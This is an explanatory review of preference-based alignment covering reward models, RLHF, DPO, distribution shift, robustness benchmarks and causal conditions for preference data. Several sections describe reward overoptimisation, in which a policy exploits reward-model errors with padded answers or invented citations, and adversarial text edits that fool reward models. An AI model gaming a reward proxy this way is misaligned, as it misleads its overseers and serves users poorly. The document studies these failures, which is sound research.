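# Making preference-based alignment robust: out-of-distribution generalisation, causal methods and uncertainty estimation

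## How does alignment from preferences work, and what can shift?

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use them for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tact or sensible caution. People who could not write the ideal answer to a question can often still tell which of two answers is better, and many such judgements can change how a model behaves. But the judgements cover only some prompts, responses and judges, and the finished model is used with others. The model is robust if what it learned from the comparisons still holds in those other cases.

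Alignment from preferences, which ChatGPT made famous, is now one of several stages in post-training, the work on a model after it has learned to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where correctness can be verified. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure.

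### From comparisons to a reward model

Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label for the one the judge preferred. The winning response is usually written $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. In the standard pipeline, the model writes both responses after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge may be a paid annotator, an expert or another language model. The choice of losing responses limits what a model can learn from the data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that if every losing response is obviously bad, the comparisons teach coarse matters such as format and little about subtle truthfulness.

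To turn labels into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward $r$ and sets the probability of preferring one response to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Even at a difference of 2, the model predicts that about one judgement in eight will favour the lower-scoring response. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on reward differences. A developer can therefore use a raw score of 3 only to compare a response with others to the same prompt, not to judge whether it is good.

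A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads the internal state at the last token (a token is a word or word fragment) and outputs one number. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points above the winner. Training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly. This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss doesn't account for why a response was preferred, so rewarding any property that separates winners from losers in the data will lower it.

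### From a reward model to a policy

The language model under training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy trains against the reward model under the objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

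Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own responses. This term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

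This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference model tilted towards high reward. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards 2 apart. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better-scored one by about 7 to 1, at $\beta = 0.5$ by 55 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by nearly 500 million to 1. A modest error in the reward model can thus become a very large error in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about errors in how a reward model combines different people's judgements.

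Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and making small updates to the policy, most famously with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training on verifiable answers uses the same objective, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that only the source of the reward differs.

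Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy's own probabilities:

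$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with a larger effect when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores new responses from the policy as it changes.

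The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Lambert notes that researchers often include it as a baseline for RLHF, and that the expensive tiers of chat products use related techniques. Changing n is also an easy way to adjust optimisation pressure, because a larger n selects more strongly for high scores, whether or not the responses deserve them.

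RLHF trains two models. The reward model learns from judges' labels on pairs of responses, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores on the policy's own samples. Even if the reward model ranks unfamiliar pairs correctly, the policy may still write poor responses to unfamiliar prompts, because it is a separate network with its own gaps in training.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It gathers everyday questions in English about common drugs, has its starting model write two answers to each, and asks pharmacists to choose between them. The pharmacists always prefer the more correct answer. In 80 per cent of pairs, the more correct answer is also the longer one, because short answers tend to leave out doses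 and interactions.

**New kinds of prompt.** After release, people ask about rare conditions, paste in laboratory results or write in Yoruba. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes how fine-tuning on mostly English text generalises to many other languages, but fails unpredictably on languages with little training data and on text in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

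**New kinds of response.** The company might use its reward model to score answers from a different language model. More often, training itself causes the shift. As the policy is trained to earn more reward, its answers drift away from the ones the pharmacists compared, perhaps towards long lists of caveats with invented citations. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the reward-model parameters that fit best on pairs from the starting model, $\theta^\circ$, with those that fit best on pairs from the current policy, $\theta^*$. On the current policy's responses, the loss of $\theta^\circ$ is at least as high as that of $\theta^*$, and the two are typically equal only at the first training step, so even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers would not close the gap.

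Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, which seems safe. If one did, unlimited data would be enough in principle, because a language model gives every response some non-zero probability and so would eventually produce them all. Most of those responses are missing from any real dataset. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls.

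**New judges.** The company may later want to please patients, or may replace the pharmacists with a cheaper language model. The prompts and answers stay the same, but the labels change. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats each annotator as having a hidden reward function, so a single reward model fits some blend of them. If we relax the earlier assumption, we can compare two equally correct answers, one cautious and one blunt. If 60 per cent of pharmacists prefer the cautious one, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 in its favour. If only 30 per cent of patients prefer it, the right difference for them is −0.85, so a model that fits the pharmacists perfectly ranks the two answers in the wrong order for patients. Statisticians call this concept shift, because the rule that links inputs to labels has changed. The two cases above are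 usually called covariate shift, because the inputs change while the rule stays fixed.

**A changed correlation between features.** Suppose the topics, language and pharmacists stay the same, but the company switches to a starting model that pads its weak answers. The longer answer is now the more correct one in only 40 per cent of pairs, so a reward model that only counted words would pick the winner 40 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent before the switch. Zhao analyses a toy version in which the label depends on one feature in every environment, while a second feature agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. If that rate is the same throughout the training data, there is no way to tell from the data that the second feature is unstable.

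In practice the shifts overlap. A policy that earns reward for length will start to write long answers whether or not they are correct, which produces unfamiliar responses and breaks the old correlation at the same time. Distinguishing the shifts still helps when reading claims about robustness. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods across published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments, and found none that did best under every kind of change. Their agents were not language models, but a claim that a reward model is robust is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

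### Features and uncertainty

A core feature is a property of a response that causes people to prefer it, such as correctness in the pharmacy example. A spurious feature, such as length in that example, correlates with preference in the training data but doesn't cause it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different test, describing the problem as rewarding attributes that predict labels without tracking the quality of the response. If the pharmacists simply liked long answers, length would cause their preference without adding quality. It would then be a core feature by the causal definition, and the fault would lie with the judges. Style isn't spurious by default either, since much of preference training is meant to get it right.

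Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is real noise or disagreement in the judgements, which more data would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data, so more data would reduce it. A reward model that gives two answers the same score predicts a probability of 0.5, whichever kind is present. The scores may be equal because 1,000 pharmacists compared answers like these and divided 500 to 500, which is aleatoric uncertainty. They may also be equal by accident because the training data contain almost nothing similar, which is epistemic uncertainty. With ten labels split evenly, the standard error on the proportion is about 0.16, compared with about 0.016 for 1,000 labels.

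An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response, so it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A lack of data also doesn't reliably produce a prediction near 0.5. Zhao warns that neural networks can be confidently wrong far from their training distribution, and a reward model may well give very different scores to two answers unlike any it trained on. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires an additional method, such as training an ensemble of reward models and using their disagreement as the estimate.

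### Three routes to robustness

No method can cope with arbitrary shift, and Zhao gives a short proof. To apply it to the pharmacy, suppose the comparisons contain nothing about children's doses, and imagine two worlds whose judges agree on every question in the data but want opposite answers on children's doses. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any learning method produces the same reward model in both, and that model is wrong in at least one of them. Robustness therefore always depends on some assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and the three routes differ mainly in that assumption.

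Methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation aim to produce predictors that work across distributions. They typically need data from several settings, such as different clinics or languages, and they assume that future differences will resemble the differences among those settings. For example, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model fitted to older responses and keeps adapting it to the responses the policy currently writes. In their 2024 agenda of more than 200 open research questions, Anwar and colleagues asked (question 80) whether OOD generalisation methods or written critiques could be used to improve fine-tuning so that models stop relying on spurious features.

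Causal methods try to identify the features that drive preference and make the score depend only on those. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) treats factual content as the causal feature and style as the spurious one. This assumes that someone can tell the two apart, or can vary one while holding the other fixed. If that works, the score should remain reliable when the correlation between the two changes. The approach helps less when the judges change, because new judges may care about different things.

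Uncertainty methods have a more modest aim, to detect when a score cannot be trusted, which is different from making the score correct. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It is very accurate on the images it accepts but useless to anyone with the new scanner. Abstaining is also harder during policy training, because the algorithm needs a numerical reward for every response it samples. The usual substitutes are to lower a response's reward in proportion to the uncertainty of its score, known as pessimism, or to collect more labels from the judges.

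## How much do reward models fail when their inputs shift?

How much accuracy a reward model loses depends heavily on what has shifted. In the experiments below, translating the prompts lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, testing on a different preference dataset lowers it by about 5 on average, and swapping the layout of two maths answers can lower it by more than 20. These losses are larger than they look because guessing gets half of two-way comparisons right. A fall from 75 to 65 per cent therefore removes two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

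### Translated and garbled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a small open reward model that judges summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
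|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. To compute the calibration error, predictions were sorted by confidence into ten bands. The error is the average gap between a band's mean confidence and its accuracy, with more weight given to bands with more predictions.

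Unfamiliar summaries hurt performance about three times as much as unfamiliar prompts, probably because both responses share the prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt shifts both scores equally, the ranking stays the same. Some of the drop in performance may also come from the translation software, which could have blurred the quality differences that the original judges saw.

Translated prompts slightly improved calibration. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, at increasing rates. With lightly garbled summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavily garbled ones, confidence collapsed as well, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. But a reward model that outputs 50 per cent on pairs it ranks correctly half the time is perfectly calibrated and still useless. It's also unclear whether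 the original labels still apply to near-gibberish. The overconfidence on lightly garbled summaries, which are closer to the training data, seems more relevant to alignment, since a policy in training usually writes fluent text.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

Like an explicit reward model, the implicit reward of a DPO policy can rank responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model...* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in five out-of-distribution settings. The implicit reward was less accurate by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at worst.

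The gap is puzzling, because both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to how each computes its score. An explicit reward model reads the score from the network's internal representation $h$ of the whole response. If we freeze those representations and take one training step on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$, the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ changes in proportion to

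$$\langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle.$$

When training an explicit reward model raises the score of the preferred response, the score of a paraphrase rises too, because the paraphrase usually has a similar representation. The implicit reward of a response $\bar{y}$ is instead a sum over its tokens, and each pairing of a token in $\bar{y}$ with a token in the training pair has its own coefficient, which is positive if the tokens match and can be negative if they differ. Raising the implicit reward of "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower that of "Certainly".

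In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to score statements of agreement above statements of disagreement, then tested them on reworded versions. The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2 per cent correctly, far worse than guessing.

A rival explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked out the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, yet never generated a valid route itself. So it doesn't need to learn to write answers to judge them.

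The results are more mixed with ordinary preference data. The table shows averages over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a general chat dataset and RewardMATH contains solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
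| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards do worse than explicit reward models when the wording changes, but they did 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of the advantage could be an artefact of a formatting quirk in one of the maths test sets, described in the discussion of benchmarks below. Either way, implicit rewards are less robust only under some shifts. The last row also shows that an explicit reward model can rank 97 per cent of maths pairs correctly and do no better than chance on everything else.

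### Moving to another preference dataset

Translation and paraphrase are artificial shifts. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one real preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and kept the two groups separate.

They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model labels the data for a stronger one. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In each run, a teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of a dataset with its original labels. It then labelled the other half, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original labels.

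Results for that comparison model show why a model tested on a new dataset should be compared with one trained on that dataset. The Llama version, trained on HelpSteer3, ranked 79.3 per cent of HelpSteer3's test pairs correctly and 61.0 per cent of those in another dataset, Anthropic Helpful. But Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, and the same model trained on it reached only 72.6 per cent there, so the shift lowered accuracy by about 12 points rather than 18. A raw comparison can also hide a loss. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 71.3 per cent on that dataset and 75.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, but training on UltraFeedback gives 77.4 per cent there, a loss of about 2 points from the shift.

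By this measure, the average loss over 24 transfers was 5.2 points with the original labels. Replacing them with the weak teacher's labels added another 1.2 points.

In Le and colleagues' full results, the student trained with the simplest method beat its teacher in 22 of 24 transfers to new datasets, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. The paper stresses less typical cases, in which a student beats its teacher only on familiar data. One Llama student gained 3.1 points over its teacher on Anthropic Harmless but nothing on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Most of the failure comes from the move to a new dataset, and better labels on the old dataset would do little to reduce it.

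It is hard to say exactly what changed between these datasets. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels also differ, since Anthropic's come from people choosing between two responses, HelpSteer3's from several annotators giving graded preferences, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4. All four kinds of shift from the previous section may be present at once. Separating them takes an experiment that varies one correlation and holds the rest fixed, which a later section describes.

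### The shift that optimisation causes

In all these tests, the researchers chose the unfamiliar responses, but a policy in training generates its own responses and drifts towards those that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this effect.

Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for true quality. Its score is called the gold reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. A policy then optimised the proxy while the researchers tracked the gold reward. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gold reward well:

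$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. (Gao and colleagues write them as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.) The gold reward starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each $d$ corresponds to a number of draws.

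Overoptimisation under best-of-n is slow, and most of the benefit comes early. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the slope of the curve, $a - 2bd$, reaches zero at $d = 2.5$. The gold reward peaks there at 1.25, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Sixteen draws already give 0.99. By 60,000 draws the gold reward has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy's score has kept rising.

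For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, where the gold reward is 1.36. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves it to a KL divergence of 20 and a gold reward of 1.79.

Why should the gold reward fall at all, and not just level off? Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy:

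$$\text{expected gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

But it always rises, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. The policy reaches responses unlike the training data, where the proxy is less closely linked to quality. In the formulas, $b$ represents this failure. It shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models were more robust. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In their setting, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this may depend on training settings.

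They chose the formula for their best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it predicted the results at 60,000. Later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The curve fitted with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. So leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. A correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

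Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh responses as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same from round to round, the formula implies that $k$ rounds add $b\,d \log k$ to the gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for reward models that write an assessment before giving a verdict, but it does not fit a law to the scores.

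The biggest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two ceilings. A policy that has moved only $K$ from a starting point that ignores reward can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, while the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of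 comparisons: a smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached with up to 8,192 draws. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak. Plain $\log M$ did nearly as well (99.0 against 99.2 per cent for the smallest proxy), so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

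The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the good fit is somewhat surprising. The experiments also used no human labels and didn't train a policy.

### Benchmarks built to test robustness

*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models used in RLHF, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response and covers chat, reasoning and safety. By early 2025 the best reward models scored above 95 per cent on it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these scores fell under 28 changes to the text that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks.

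The input shifts that make reward models fail are often small. In RewardBench's maths items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent. The classifier with the best original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes they tested, so the benchmark didn't rank the models reliably either. Some of the changes were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code, but natural ones like typing errors also caused large drops.

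RM-Bench tests resistance to style directly. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected responses. The three versions of each response differ in length and formatting. On easy pairs the better answer also has the more elaborate style, on normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the worse answer looks more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects published scores, including these:

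| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was among the best on RewardBench, but it did worse than random guessing on hard pairs. A newer model from the same series with only 0.6 billion parameters scores almost 13 points higher on those pairs, so accuracy doesn't depend on size alone.

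Average scores on RM-Bench have since risen above 90 per cent. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 92.8 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5 per cent for its own system, in which a language model consults rubrics and runs checks before it judges. This is progress against bias towards polish. But RM-Bench's styles are public, and once a developer trains against them, they no longer test an unfamiliar shift.

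*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts from people, instead of reusing prompts from other tests, to keep its inputs unfamiliar. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Some of that drop comes from the format, because in most items the reward model must pick one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. A model that beats each wrong response 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, picks the right one only 86 per cent of the time.

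The best scores are now close to that figure. Chen and colleagues report 85.0 per cent for Skill-RM and 84.1 for the Skywork model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports beating the Skywork model on RewardBench 2, by combining written criteria with automatic checks. Small judges score much lower. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that judge in words averaged between 48 and 56 per cent on five RewardBench 2 subsets, and between 72 and 79 per cent on the original RewardBench.

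### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

A benchmark averages over a fixed set of pairs, whereas optimisation searches for the responses with the highest scores. Suppose that one response in 200 contains a flaw, perhaps a confident invented citation, that makes the reward model score it above all others. About 1 per cent of random pairs will include such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. But if we sample 500 responses and keep the one with the highest score, we will choose a flawed response 92 per cent of the time. Two reward models with accuracies of 94 and 95 per cent may therefore behave very differently under optimisation, and either could be the better one.

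Accuracy also measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Wu and colleagues found that some changes to the text left the rankings mostly intact but shifted the scores drastically. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a change that barely affects benchmark accuracy could still make training unstable.

Evidence conflicts on whether benchmarks predict results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and later performance among top models, while Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for RewardBench 2.

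Finally, a benchmark uses a fixed set of judges. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that current benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for alignment, and reveal little about the preferences of different users. If the pharmacy company from the previous section decided to please patients instead of pharmacists, its reward model's benchmark score would stay the same.

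## What must preference data satisfy to predict judgements on unseen responses?

Even a very large preference dataset covers only a tiny share of the comparisons that a reward model may have to make. For the rest, the model has to predict judgements that people haven't made. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under a different choice.

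Predicting judgements on unseen responses is like inferring how a patient who received a drug in a medical trial would have fared without it. In preference learning, the treatment is the prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is the judge's label. Let $L(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the label a judge would give if shown prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, where 1 means the judge prefers $y_1$ and 0 means the judge prefers $y_2$. Each judge has such a label, called a potential outcome, for every possible comparison, but the dataset contains labels only for the comparisons that the judge saw. The aim is to learn how often judges would prefer $y_1$ in any comparison, including those missing from the data.

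### Three conditions

The first condition, consistency, is that the label in the dataset equals the potential outcome for that comparison. It fails if the label also depends on something outside the treatment. If a pharmacist tends to favour the answer on the left, a pair of answers has no single label unless the treatment includes their order. A judge's tiredness raises the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels.

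Unconfoundedness requires that the comparisons a judge sees are independent of how that judge would label them. A company can ensure this by assigning pairs to judges at random, but the condition tends to fail when people choose what they read. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example that people who use hate speech are more likely than others to engage with hateful posts and to rate them well. The average rating of those posts is therefore higher than it would be if everyone had rated them.

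Finally, positivity requires every comparison to have some probability of appearing in the data. With all three conditions,

$$P\big(L(x,y_1,y_2)=1\big) = P\big(L(x,y_1,y_2)=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2 \text{ shown}\big) = P\big(L=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2 \text{ shown}\big).$$

The first step uses unconfoundedness, which means that the judges who saw this comparison are typical of all judges. The second uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the label in the dataset. The right-hand side averages over cases in which the comparison occurred, so without positivity it would be undefined for some comparisons.

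### From texts to features

Raw text cannot satisfy positivity in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a dataset of a million pairs leaves almost every comparison unlabelled.

Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar therefore assume that judges respond to a text only through a smaller set of latent features, $z = g(x,y)$, such as correctness, tone and length. Two comparisons with the same features then have the same chance of each label, so a label on one is evidence about the other. This weakens positivity to latent overlap, which requires every combination of relevant features, but not every text, to occur with nonzero probability. Suppose only correctness and length matter, and each has two levels, giving four kinds of response. If every long answer in the data is correct and every short one is wrong, two of the four kinds are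 missing, and no amount of such data can show which feature the judges care about.

Latent overlap is still hard to satisfy, because even twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. It is also hard to verify, because nobody can list all the features that judges respond to. A developer can check whether a dataset includes short correct responses and long incorrect ones, but not whether it includes every relevant combination of features.

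If the Bradley–Terry model also holds, the data identify differences in reward, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine them:

$$r(z_1) - r(z_2) = \log \frac{P(L=1 \mid z_1, z_2)}{P(L=0 \mid z_1, z_2)}.$$

Preference comparisons don't identify absolute rewards, since Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between rewards. This doesn't harm policy training, but a pharmacy couldn't determine from comparisons alone which answers are too unsafe to give.

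As Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar acknowledge, their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The Bradley–Terry model can fill in some missing comparisons. If responses of type A beat type B by 1 point of reward, and type B beats type C by 0.5, then A beats C by 1.5, even if no judge compared the two. If correctness and length each add a fixed amount to the reward, the rewards for three of the four combinations are enough to work out the fourth. But both inferences replace data with an assumption about the shape of the reward. The second fails if, for example, judges prefer longer responses only when the answer is correct.

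### When two features rarely come apart

The UltraFeedback dataset contains separate ratings of each response for several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar trained reward models on versions of the dataset that varied the correlation between these two qualities. They measured accuracy on similar data and on shifted data, where the training correlation no longer held. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on the shifted data fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent, a loss of almost half the advantage over guessing. Accuracy on similar data barely changed, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

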